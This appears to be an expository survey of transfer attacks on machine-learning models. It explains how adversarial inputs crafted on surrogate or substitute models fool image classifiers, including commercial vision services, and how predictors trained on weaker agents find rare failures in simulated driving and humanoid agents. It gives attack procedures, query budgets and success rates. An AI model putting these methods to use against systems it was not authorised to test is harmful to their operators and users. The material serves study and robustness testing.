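# Surrogate models and transfer attacks when the target system is costly to query

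## How a surrogate attack works and why a target may be costly to query

In a transfer attack, a tester searches for inputs that make one machine-learning model fail, then tries those inputs on another. The second model is the target, whose failures the tester wants to know about. The first is the surrogate, a stand-in that is cheaper to run or easier to get. A thousand tries on the surrogate may cost almost nothing.

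The method grew out of a finding from the early 2010s that an image altered slightly to fool one classifier often fools others too, even ones with a different architecture or training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation. Much of the work since has come from computer security, where the attacker cannot see inside a commercial system. Someone testing a system for its developer or a regulator can follow the same procedure for a different reason, which is that each run of the target is too costly to use on blind search.

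### Terms

An adversarial input is one chosen because it makes a model fail, such as an altered photograph, an extra sentence in a question or a line of play in a board game. A query is one run of a model on one input, and its cost includes whatever it takes to judge the output. Transfer happens when an input or strategy found on the surrogate also makes the target fail, and the transfer rate is the share of candidates found on the surrogate that do so. In zero-shot transfer, the tester neither adjusts the target nor queries it during the search. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses this setting, with full access to the surrogates and no queries to the target until the altered image is finished. The alternative is direct probing, or searching on the target itself.

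A transfer rate means little without the base failure rate, which is how often the target fails on ordinary inputs. If 30 of 100 candidates make the target fail, the surrogate has helped considerably when the base rate is 2%, but very little when it is 28%. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) handles this by counting a candidate only if the original input fooled neither model and the altered version fools the surrogate. That works well for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture, but less well when answers vary from run to run. A target that fails at random on a fifth of its runs will often get the original right and then fail on about a fifth of the altered versions, whatever the alteration, so the tester also needs a control, such as harmless changes of the same size.

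The tester's level of access to a model determines which searches are possible. With white-box access, the tester can see the weights (the numbers a network learned in training) and so can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input affects the output. With gray-box access, the tester can run the network on any input and read the result, but cannot see the weights. Black-box access gives only the system's final outputs. For a chess engine, gray-box access would mean reading the network's own evaluation of any position, and black-box access would mean seeing only the moves the engine plays. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, divides black-box services into those that return only a label and those that also return confidence scores for a few labels or all of them. In a transfer attack, the tester usually has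 white-box access to the surrogate and black-box access to the target.

### What makes a query costly

Most obviously, a run takes money and time. For example, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems in research mathematics in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each attempt at a problem has a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. An attempt ends when it produces a verified solution or reaches either limit, according to the protocol in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). One model's pass over the benchmark cost roughly $20,000. All of Epoch AI's attempts with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including less systematic ones with larger budgets, cost more than $220,000 in compute.

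A search for failures can take many queries. In one comparison of attacks on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues allowed each attack 100,000 queries, which would cost $30 million at $300 a run. The more efficient attacks in their survey often succeed in fewer than 100 queries, but they need confidence scores for every label and count any wrong answer as a success. Even 100 queries would cost $30,000 for each input. Random variation adds to the cost, because a single failed run is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the Erdős problems in two of four attempts and another in one of three, though the budgets and set-up also varied.

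The compute a Go or chess engine uses per query depends partly on a setting: the number of positions it examines before each move, called visits. More visits make the engine stronger but slower, so the same engine with fewer visits can serve as a faster, weaker surrogate for the target.

An attacker with enough money may still have limited access to the target. Commercial services impose rate limits, and some attackers cannot query the target at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone writing malware to evade a classifier that only the victim can run. They also mention that attackers may want to avoid suspicion, which is hardly a concern for an invited auditor.

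Judging a target's output can take far more work than running the target. Epoch AI calls the checking of proofs in ordinary language "extremely labor intensive", so its benchmark accepts only proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets software do the checking. This mostly shifts the work to writing the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model's resolution of one Erdős problem ran to 18 pages, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Judging is hardest with superhuman systems, those that outperform the best people at their task, because people cannot reliably judge their answers by eye. In a game, for example, an odd-looking move may be a blunder, or it may be better than anything the judge would have found.

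Finally, a test can do harm. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked only classifiers they had created on their own accounts on commercial platforms, so nobody else's system was at risk. Testing a self-driving car on a public road to find out what makes it miss a stop sign would not be as safe.

### Four ways to use a surrogate

The simplest approach is to attack one surrogate and submit the result. The tester takes an input x that the surrogate gets right and computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss J, a measure of how wrong its answer is. Every component of the input then moves by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

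x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this one-step rule as the fast gradient sign method. Later methods take many smaller steps and, after each one, bring the input back within the permitted distance of the original if it has moved too far. The tester keeps the altered inputs that fool the surrogate and sends each to the target once.

Improving an attack on the surrogate does not always improve it on the target. Tramèr and colleagues compared several methods on handwritten digits. One method, which used optimisation to find small perturbations, fooled the surrogate on 93% of the test images, but only 17% of its perturbations carried over to the target, against 95% for a one-step gradient attack. The usual explanation is overfitting, in which the search exploits quirks of the surrogate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*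 (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theoretical bound, in which an input's expected success on the target depends on its success on the surrogates, on how flat the surrogates' loss is around it (so that a slightly different model would still fail there), and on how far the surrogates differ from the target. A tester can work on the first two without querying the target, but the difference between surrogates and target is much harder to know in advance.

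Attacking an ensemble is the standard remedy for overfitting. The tester looks for one input that fools several surrogates at once. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes the search as choosing x′ to minimise

−log(Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′, l′)) + λ‖x′ − x‖

Here Jᵢ is surrogate i's score for a chosen wrong label l′, the weights αᵢ sum to 1, and λ sets the penalty for changing the input a lot. The tester then submits x′ to a model outside the ensemble. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) argues that an input which stays adversarial for several models is more likely to fool another. Ensembles helped most clearly with the hard task of producing one particular wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that alterations made for this purpose almost never produced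 the intended label on a second model without an ensemble, but a large proportion did with one. Alterations meant to produce any wrong label already transferred easily.

An ensemble of surrogates probably helps only if its members differ substantially. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers of the same design, differing only in their random seed. They optimised attacks against one, three, five or seven of them, and the number seemed to make no difference to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in an ensemble of twelve similar networks, which misclassified 87.9% of adversarial images aimed at a single member and 91.1% of those aimed at all twelve. Near-copies share most of their weaknesses, so a tester learns little about an unfamiliar target by adding another one.

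A tester with no suitable surrogate can train a substitute on the target's own answers. Papernot and colleagues worked out the procedure for classifiers that return nothing but a label:

1. Collect a small set of representative inputs, for example ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. Its exact type and size turned out to matter relatively little.
3. Query the target for a label on every input in the set.
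4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. For each input, add a new one, shifted in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, and go back to step 3.
6. After a few rounds, attack the substitute with white-box methods and submit the results to the target.

Step 5 saves queries by choosing which inputs to label. Labelling every possible input is infeasible, and when Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. The shifted inputs probe the regions where the target's label is about to change, and copying the target there matters more than the substitute's overall accuracy. The set still doubles each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six doublings. That is a modest number of queries for a commercial image service, but for a target that costs $300 a run, the total is about $1.9 million, which makes the strategy too expensive.

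The remaining approach uses the surrogate to choose which inputs to send to the target. The tester runs a wide search on the surrogate, ranks the candidates by how badly the surrogate fails on them, and queries the target in that order. The target's responses then guide further search. Suya and colleagues call such methods hybrid attacks and describe two main forms. In one, the surrogate gives a direct search on the target a better starting point or a narrower space to explore. In the other, the target's responses are used to improve the surrogates, through further training or by reweighting the members of an ensemble. In one of their experiments, adding surrogate models to a weaker query-based attack overturned a published claim that a newer attack was better. The approach reduces total effort only if the top-ranked candidates succeed on the target often enough to justify the work of finding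 them.

### Why failures carry over

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of adversarial inputs that transfer between image classifiers ranges from a few percent to almost 100%. An explanation of transfer therefore has to account for why some inputs transfer and others don't, and both outcomes occur even with two linear classifiers.

A linear classifier multiplies each component of the input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and classifies the input by whether the score is above or below zero. In this example, the surrogate has weights (1, −2, 0.5), the target has weights (0.8, −1, −0.3), and the tester can change each component by at most 1. Goodfellow and colleagues show that under this limit, the change that raises the score most has the same signs as the weights, and it shifts the score by the sum of their absolute values. For the surrogate,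 that change is (1, −1, 1), which raises the score by 3.5, and reversing it lowers the score by the same amount.

On the target, the same step shifts the score by 0.8 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.5, while the best direct step, (1, −1, −1), would shift it by 2.1. The two models' weights differ in sign only for the third weight, which reduces the shift by twice that weight's size, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If an input's score is 1.2 from zero, the transferred step still flips the target's answer. If the score is 1.8 from zero, the transferred step fails where the direct step would have worked. The tester could flip that input too with a transferred step slightly above 1.2 per component, but a direct attack needs only about 0.86.

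Real inputs have thousands of components rather than three, and with that many, even loose agreement between surrogate and target makes a transferred step much more effective than a random one. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 weights of equal size and the surrogate has the right sign on 60% of them. The transferred step then achieves a fifth of the best possible shift, because 60% of the components push in the intended direction and 40% push against it. A step with random signs would typically achieve about a hundredth.

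Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same mechanism to operate, and that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested this with adversarial images from a deep network. When a simple, nearly linear classifier also misclassified an image, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A much less linear classifier did so 54.3% of the time. They did not claim that linearity explained every shared mistake, and later work has mostly settled on two broader explanations.

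One explanation for why attacks transfer between models is that the models learn the same brittle features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function from an input to a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small adversarial change to the input can destroy or reverse the correlation. To show that non-robust features can be useful, they altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. Every new label looked wrong to a person, but a new model trained on this dataset still reached good accuracy on unaltered test images. Since independently trained models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, an attack on those features should work on all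 of them.

This account predicts that transfer will depend on what the two models learned from and how they learned it, and the evidence mostly supports this. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared pretraining and training data mattered most for one attack, but a shared network architecture mattered more for another. Awad and colleagues studied adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on adversarial inputs and so should lead it to rely on different features. Attacks from ordinary surrogates left hardened targets with 48% accuracy on average, while attacks from hardened surrogates reduced it to 13%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also found weak transfer between hardened and ordinary models and stronger transfer among hardened ones, even for a simple attack. A tester facing a hardened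 target should therefore look for a hardened surrogate.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these patterns don't deserve to be called features. They found that non-robust features that help in ordinary supervised learning were of little use under other training methods, such as contrastive learning and diffusion models, and they regard these features as shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. If they are right, shared features are a weaker reason to expect attacks to transfer between models trained by different methods, even on the same images.

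The other explanation is that different models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a classifier's answer changes, often lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance from a test image to each model's boundary, and the distance between two models' boundaries along the same line. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the image, even between a neural network and a simple logistic regression. With two neural networks, the surrogate's boundary lay 1.64 units from the image in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary lay 0.32 units from the surrogate's. Adversarial training of the target widened that gap to 0.63. Their attack moved images by 5 units, well past both boundaries.

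If attacks transfer because the two models' boundaries are aligned, a change that barely fools the surrogate should transfer poorly and a larger one should transfer well. The 17% result for small perturbations fits this. But Gupta and colleagues found in image experiments that allowing a larger change strengthened the attack on the surrogate without improving transfer. Their task was harder, though, because a single perturbation had to push 20 different images into one chosen wrong class, which takes more than crossing the nearest boundary.

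Gupta and colleagues also identify where either explanation applies. They consider two networks that compute the same function but encode the input differently inside. Any change to the input affects both networks identically, but a change to the internal representation may not, because the second network's encoding may be a rotated version of the first's. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average effect on the second network is zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or 3.5% when H is 512. Consistent with this, changes to the raw image transferred between their classifiers, and changes to the inner layers mostly did not.

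Even attacks that change the input can fail to transfer between models that perform the same task. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studied pairs of models that pack many features into few dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. When correlations across the training data led both models to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when the features correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

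Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which transfer disappears. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then coloured two central pixels so that the product of their values identified the digit. The linear model cannot compute this product and so does not use it, while the quadratic model learns to rely on it. Each model still had adversarial inputs, but these no longer fooled the other model. A surrogate that cannot represent a feature the target relies on will miss the failures that feature causes, however accurate the surrogate is.

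## Commercial image-recognition services attacked through local models

The first attacks on commercial classifiers used substitutes trained on labels returned by the targets. Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, a company that trained image classifiers on customers' data and ran them on its own servers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later they had a classifier that they could query but not inspect. Its accuracy was 94.97%.

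The researchers trained two substitutes, one starting from 150 images in a standard test set and the other from 100 digits handwritten on a laptop trackpad. They used the handwritten digits to check that the attack didn't require images like the target's training data. Repeated doubling expanded the handwritten set to 6,400 labelled images and would take the other to 9,600. Neither substitute classified digits well, with accuracies of 81% for the first and 67% for the handwritten one. The researchers used each substitute to alter 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of the images from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second.

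Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google took fewer queries to attack. Substitutes trained on 800 labels produced images that Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%, compared with base failure rates of about 8%. Both substitutes were logistic regressions, which are much simpler than neural networks, and Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was also a logistic regression. A neural-network substitute trained on 800 labels reached only 87.44% against Amazon and needed 6,400 to match the logistic regression. Two changes to the procedure reduced the number of queries in longer runs. After the third round, the tester extends only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round instead of the whole set, and periodically reverses the direction of the shift. With both changes, substitutes trained with 2,000 queries performed about as well on average as those trained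 with 6,400.

The classifiers' baseline errors explain little of these rates, but the size of the change may explain more. A step of 0.3 is large, and as Papernot and colleagues increased the step, the MetaMind classifier labeled most digits as 4 or 8, regardless of the true digit. The targets were also unusually easy to imitate, because each was a classifier for the ten digits that a service had trained on a public dataset, and the researchers knew which dataset. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) contrasts Google's Prediction API, which learned from the customer's own data, with its Cloud Vision service, which came already trained on a large amount of Google's data. Outsiders have no comparable way to know what data Cloud Vision learned from.

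### Four ready-made services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four ready-made services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They trained each surrogate on public images without buying any labels, and sent the services only the finished attacks.

The surrogates were mostly ResNets, a common family of image-recognition networks, with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Mao and colleagues trained each size with and without pretraining on a large image collection, using plain, augmented or adversarial images. To compare architectures, they added one surrogate from each of two other families, VGG and Inception. With nine attack algorithms, this gave 180 settings. They altered the same 200 pictures in each setting, producing 36,000 altered images per task. The two tasks were recognising objects from ten classes and classifying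 faces as male or female, which Google's service did not offer. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.1, again on a scale from 0 to 1. This is enough to leave faintly visible noise, and Mao and colleagues describe their experiments as a stress test.

Scoring the results took some care because a commercial service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, drawn from a vocabulary that the surrogate doesn't share. AWS Rekognition labeled a picture of a baseball "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in that order. It labeled a handwritten zero "text", "number" and "symbol", so the digit experiments could not have been scored there. Mao and colleagues went through each service's labels for the unaltered pictures and listed by hand which ones counted as correct for each class. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu.

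An object counted as missed if no acceptable label remained above the threshold. An image counted separately as a match if the service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate. It could be a match without being a miss, because the service's list might include both that class and an acceptable label. The table gives averages over all the ResNet settings.

| Service | Object missed | Surrogate's wrong class returned | Women classified as men | Men classified as women |
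|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

The services rank differently from column to column. Aliyun missed the fewest objects but returned the surrogate's wrong class nearly as often as Google. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these figures, because the figures depend on ten object classes and a hand-made list of labels.

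The averages describe an inexperienced attacker who picks a setting at random. Transfer works poorly for that attacker, but it succeeds consistently enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The smallest rate in the table, 2.8%, is about seven standard errors above zero. Mao and colleagues conclude that the services should take the threat seriously, because each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing and a better choice of attack raises the rate.

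The rates in the table include base failures, though, so zero is the wrong comparison. The attacks can be compared with each other, because they all started from the same 200 pictures and so faced the same base failures. In the regression that Mao and colleagues fitted to the object results, the fast gradient sign method produced about 12 percentage points more misses than the attacks that look for the smallest change. At least that much of its success must therefore come from the alteration. The method's estimated miss rate in the same regression is about 31% for Google, 27% for Baidu, 15% for AWS and 14% for Aliyun.

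Another of their experiments suggests that the surrogate may have contributed little. They added random noise to a picture, moving every pixel value up or down by exactly 0.1, and drew new noise until the picture fooled a surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. These pictures fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. The fast gradient sign method changes a picture by nearly the same total amount, but the noise fooled every service more often than the regression predicts for that method.

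Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that transfer depends far more on the total size of a change (its L₂ norm, the square root of the summed squares) than on the largest change to any one pixel. The correlation between total size and the miss rate was above 0.8. Many of these failures may also occur because noisy pictures are hard to recognise, not because the surrogate and the service share a weakness. The surrogate did screen the noise, though, so it may have selected pictures that are easy to misread. Sending the services pictures with unscreened noise of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

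### Laboratory rules that failed on the services

Several rules from laboratory work did not hold against commercial services. Demontis and colleagues concluded in 2019 that simpler surrogates transfer better. For object recognition, Mao and colleagues found no difference between ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers. VGG-16 caused about 8 percentage points more misses than VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no better than VGG-11. The simplest ResNet did have an advantage on faces. Part of the disagreement may come from network size, because the most complex surrogate in the earlier work had two layers. A network that small reached only about 15% accuracy on the ten object classes, too low to be useful as a surrogate.

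Su and colleagues reported in 2018 that attacks made on VGG networks transfer to all kinds of targets, while attacks made on other networks rarely transfer outside their own family, but no family dominated on the commercial services. A third rule was that an attack transfers better if the surrogate is more confident in its wrong answer, measured by the gap between the two highest raw scores. Raising the required gap from 60 to 200 left the researchers with about a quarter fewer adversarial images and brought no improvement at AWS. The gap between the corresponding probabilities predicted transfer better than the gap between raw scores.

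The most puzzling result is that pretraining the surrogates lowered one measure of transfer and raised the other. On objects, pretrained surrogates caused 1.8 points fewer misses but 2.0 points more matches with the surrogate's wrong class. They were also about 5% more accurate, so they would be expected to resemble a commercial model more closely and transfer better. If pretraining brings a surrogate closer to the target, both figures should rise, and if it takes it further away, both should fall. Mao and colleagues conclude that "model similarity" is not well defined for transfer attacks. They tentatively suggest that misses depend on where the surrogate's decision boundary lies, while matches depend more on finding the direction that leads towards the wrong class.

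Some laboratory findings also held for the commercial services. One-step attacks beat their iterative counterparts, by 7 points for the fast gradient sign method. Images that the surrogate misclassified before any alteration also made better starting points. This is useful to an attacker but hard to interpret as transfer, because an image that one model gets wrong unaltered is more likely to be one that another model also gets wrong unaltered.

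Overall, the choice of surrogate mattered little. Which service was attacked explained 64.5% of the variation in miss rates between settings, and the attack algorithm explained roughly another 24%. The surrogate's pretraining and training data together added about 1%, and its depth added nothing measurable. The calculation did not include architecture.

### Surrogate choice and target queries in later benchmarks

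Later work on ensembles finds the opposite, that the choice of surrogate matters most. In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that combine several surrogates and then query the target to refine the result. They argue that earlier tests of such attacks were biased, since the number of surrogates ranged from 3 to 20, the targets were weak, and the tests did not establish whether the queries were needed. Their own comparison covers 17 settings on two image datasets. The settings fall into three groups: surrogates from the same family of architectures as the target, surrogates from different families, and hardened targets.

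Success depended mostly on the choice of surrogates. Attacks built on surrogates from the target's own family transferred well, but success rates dropped sharply with surrogates from other families. Brau and colleagues attribute most of the reported progress in this kind of attack to the similarity between surrogates and target, and little of it to better algorithms.

The two results are compatible if the commercial models were about equally unlike every surrogate that Mao and colleagues tried. Swapping one ResNet for another would then change little, as it would in a *TransferBench* setting where none of the surrogates come from the target's family. An outsider attacking a commercial service is likely to have only dissimilar surrogates, but a developer testing its own large model can usually use a smaller or earlier model of the same family.

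A third benchmark shows how wide the gap between families can be. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran them under the same conditions. They normally used a 50-layer ResNet as the surrogate and allowed each pixel to change by up to 16/255, or about 0.06. The table shows four attacks on the surrogate and three other models. VGG-16, like the surrogate, is a convolutional network, which processes an image through small sliding filters. ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to the others.

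| Attack | Surrogate itself | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| The same in ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA, a later gradient method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The basic ten-step attack almost always fools the surrogate but transfers worse than a single-step attack, as it did on the commercial services. Later methods have removed that trade-off. GRA fools the surrogate about as often as the basic ten-step attack and fools VGG-16 more than twice as often. So the 2022 advice from Mao and colleagues to prefer one-step attacks applies only when the alternative is an older iterative method. Every attack in the table fools the transformer much less often than it fools VGG-16. Wang and colleagues also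 found that some published methods did no better than established baselines when tested under equal conditions.

If surrogates close to the target transfer best, a tester might choose among candidates by measuring how often each agrees with the target on ordinary inputs. The digit experiments offer some support for this. Papernot and colleagues trained nine substitutes of different designs on the labels of a target they had built themselves. The three least accurate substitutes had transfer rates between 43% and 54%, and the other six had rates between 61% and 76%. But the pattern did not hold for a traffic-sign classifier, where a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred as well as or better than two with 71%.

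The pretraining result shows a further limit, since a surrogate that is closer to the target by one measure can be worse for one kind of failure and better for another. Measuring agreement also requires the target's answers. This may be practical when the target has already run on a standard test set, but when queries are expensive, it uses up the ones the surrogate was meant to save.

Whether queries to the target are worth their cost depends on how the tester uses them. Papernot and colleagues used them to train surrogates, and attacks built on the neural-network surrogates transferred better when there were more labels to train on. Brau and colleagues tested ensemble attacks that use queries to adjust the weight of each surrogate, but this never beat weighting all surrogates equally. Using queries only to check whether a candidate had worked, without changing the weights, gave better results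 than the strategies that adjusted them.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reports that attacking the target directly succeeds more than 99% of the time in the standard setting, and 94% of the time when the target reveals only part of its scores. These rates are far higher than those of transfer attacks on commercial services, but the direct attack needs many queries for each image.

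### Hardened targets

Adversarial training makes transfer much harder if the training covers changes as large as the attacker's. In a test on a local digit classifier, Papernot and colleagues trained the target to withstand changes of 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Images made on a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time, while images made with the target's own gradients fooled it only 10.12% of the time. The training had flattened the target's gradients near ordinary images, so they gave little information about which changes would fool it, but such changes still existed. The substitute had not been trained this way, and its gradients could still be used to find them. Testing a model only with its own gradients can therefore make it seem more robust than it is, which an attack through a surrogate would reveal.

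This advantage disappeared when the training used changes of 0.3. Attacks with changes of 0.3 then succeeded 1.31% of the time through the substitute and 0.91% of the time directly. With changes of 0.4, larger than any in the training, direct attacks succeeded 29.56% of the time and attacks through the substitute 10.30%.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) repeated the comparison at a larger scale, testing 13 attacks on ImageNet classifiers with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel. Most of the attacks failed even against simple adversarial training. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded 87.39% of the time on an ordinary model and 2.17% on a hardened one that Salman and colleagues published in 2020. Models that resisted strong white-box attacks also tended to resist black-box ones, so a tester who knows a target's white-box results can guess whether a transfer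 attack is likely to succeed.

This seems to contradict the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which every attack in the table scored at least 39% against the adversarially trained model. Their attacks were allowed changes four times as large, but the difference in scoring probably matters more. Wang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, even if the model was already wrong before the attack, whereas Djilani and colleagues count a success only if the alteration changes the model's answer. In the benchmark, the basic ten-step attack appears to succeed more often against the adversarially trained model than against the ordinary VGG-16, which would be very odd if the attack were causing the errors. Most of the 40% is more likely the adversarially trained model's error rate without any attack, with GRA adding perhaps 10 points.

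Hardened surrogates partly restore attack success against hardened targets, which is consistent with the evidence on shared features. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, they raised success by 6.49 points on average. The largest change they highlight is for BASES, an attack that uses queries to reweight its ensemble. Its success against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the ensemble included recent hardened models. BASES queried the target in both cases, so the gain came from the surrogates. Publishing a hardened model therefore also gives attackers a better surrogate for other hardened models. Still, 12.55% is low, and Brau and colleagues also list robust targets as an open problem for ensemble attacks.

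### Predicting whether one image will transfer

All these rates are averages over many images, so they don't tell a tester whether a particular altered image will fool the target. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that nobody can know this in advance without seeing the target's weights. Their experiment gave the attacker every other advantage, because the surrogate and 100 targets had the same architecture, training data and training algorithm, and differed only in their random starting weights. For each of 1,000 digit images, the researchers found 100 alterations that fooled the surrogate, then recorded what share of the 100 targets each alteration fooled.

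The same altered image could fool some targets and not others, even though the targets differed only in their starting weights. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to the gaps in any training set. Where a model has seen few examples, training hardly moves its decision boundary from where the random starting weights put it, so two otherwise identical models can disagree there. The share of targets fooled depended much more on the original image than on the alteration. Its standard deviation was 0.18 across all 100,000 altered images, but averaged only 0.02 among alterations of the same image.

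They conclude that transfer attacks are much less dangerous than the usual success rates suggest. For example, someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system would not accept even an 80% chance of success, because failure means being caught. This argument is weaker for an invited tester, who loses only one query when a candidate fails. Transfer may also usually be more predictable than it was in this experiment, because the attack method leaves each altered image very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small difference between models can change the answer. With larger changes to the image, transfer should depend less on the starting weights.

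For testing, the difference in how well images transfer may be the more useful result. If some images transfer to most models and others to few, and the particular alteration hardly matters, a tester can train several surrogates from different starting weights, count how many each image fools, and send the images that fool the most to the target first. This should raise the share of attempts that succeed, though no single attempt is certain, provided the surrogates are similar enough to the target for the ranking to apply to it.

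## Simulated cars and humanoids: learning where an agent fails from its weaker versions

Quickly ranking candidates before trying them on the target can save far more work when the target is an agent, which takes many actions in a row and may fail only once in thousands of runs. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested two kinds of agent at DeepMind. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

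Each run, called an episode, begins from a starting condition, which is the shape of the track for the car or a standing pose for the humanoid. The tester can choose the starting condition but can't control the randomness in what follows. Unlike an attacker who alters images, the tester uses only starting conditions that the agent would ordinarily encounter, so any failure could also happen in normal use.

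The median humanoid agent, trained for just under 300,000 episodes, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no failure. A tester who ran 300,000, more than the training took, would still have about a 6.5% chance of seeing none. Safer agents need even more random testing. A manufacturer has to drive a car at least 100 million miles to show by random testing that it crashes less than once in 100 million miles.

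### Training a predictor on old failures

During training, an agent fails far more often than it does at the end, and the developer can record those failures at almost no extra cost. Uesato and colleagues used the records to train a failure probability predictor, a small neural network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition. The predictor is the surrogate here, although it cannot drive or stand up itself. The procedure has five steps:

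1. During training, record the starting condition of each episode, how far training has progressed, how much random noise the training procedure is adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent fails.
2. Discard the earliest records, when the agent fails very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train the predictor to estimate the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
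4. Draw many ordinary starting conditions at random (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) and score each one with the predictor.
5. Run the target agent only on the condition with the highest score. If it succeeds, return to step 4 and draw a new set.

Drawing a new set of starting conditions each time protects the tester against errors in the learned predictor. If the predictor were perfect, repeatedly running the agent on the most dangerous condition would find a failure fastest. But if the predictor is wrong about that condition, every repeat is wasted.

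The method needs failures from weaker versions because the target supplies too few. Uesato and colleagues explain why those failures are useful with a simplified model:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

Here f is the probability of failure, x is the starting condition and θ is the version of the agent. The function g describes how dangerous each starting condition is, and h describes how prone each version is to failing. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the target, the same number of episodes yields on average 100 times as many failures from which to learn g.

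The predictor can't learn h accurately for the target, because the target has hardly ever failed. But the search depends only on how g compares across starting conditions. If g is 0.2 for one pose and 0.02 for another, the first pose is ten times as dangerous whether h is 1 or 0.001, so the tester would run the same pose either way. Uesato and colleagues don't claim that real agents follow this model exactly, and their network can also learn that some conditions become safer faster than others during training.

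### How quickly the search finds a failure

The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure. Each entry is the median over five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Agent | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Using the predictor | Speed-up over random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No useful failures to replay | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
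| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

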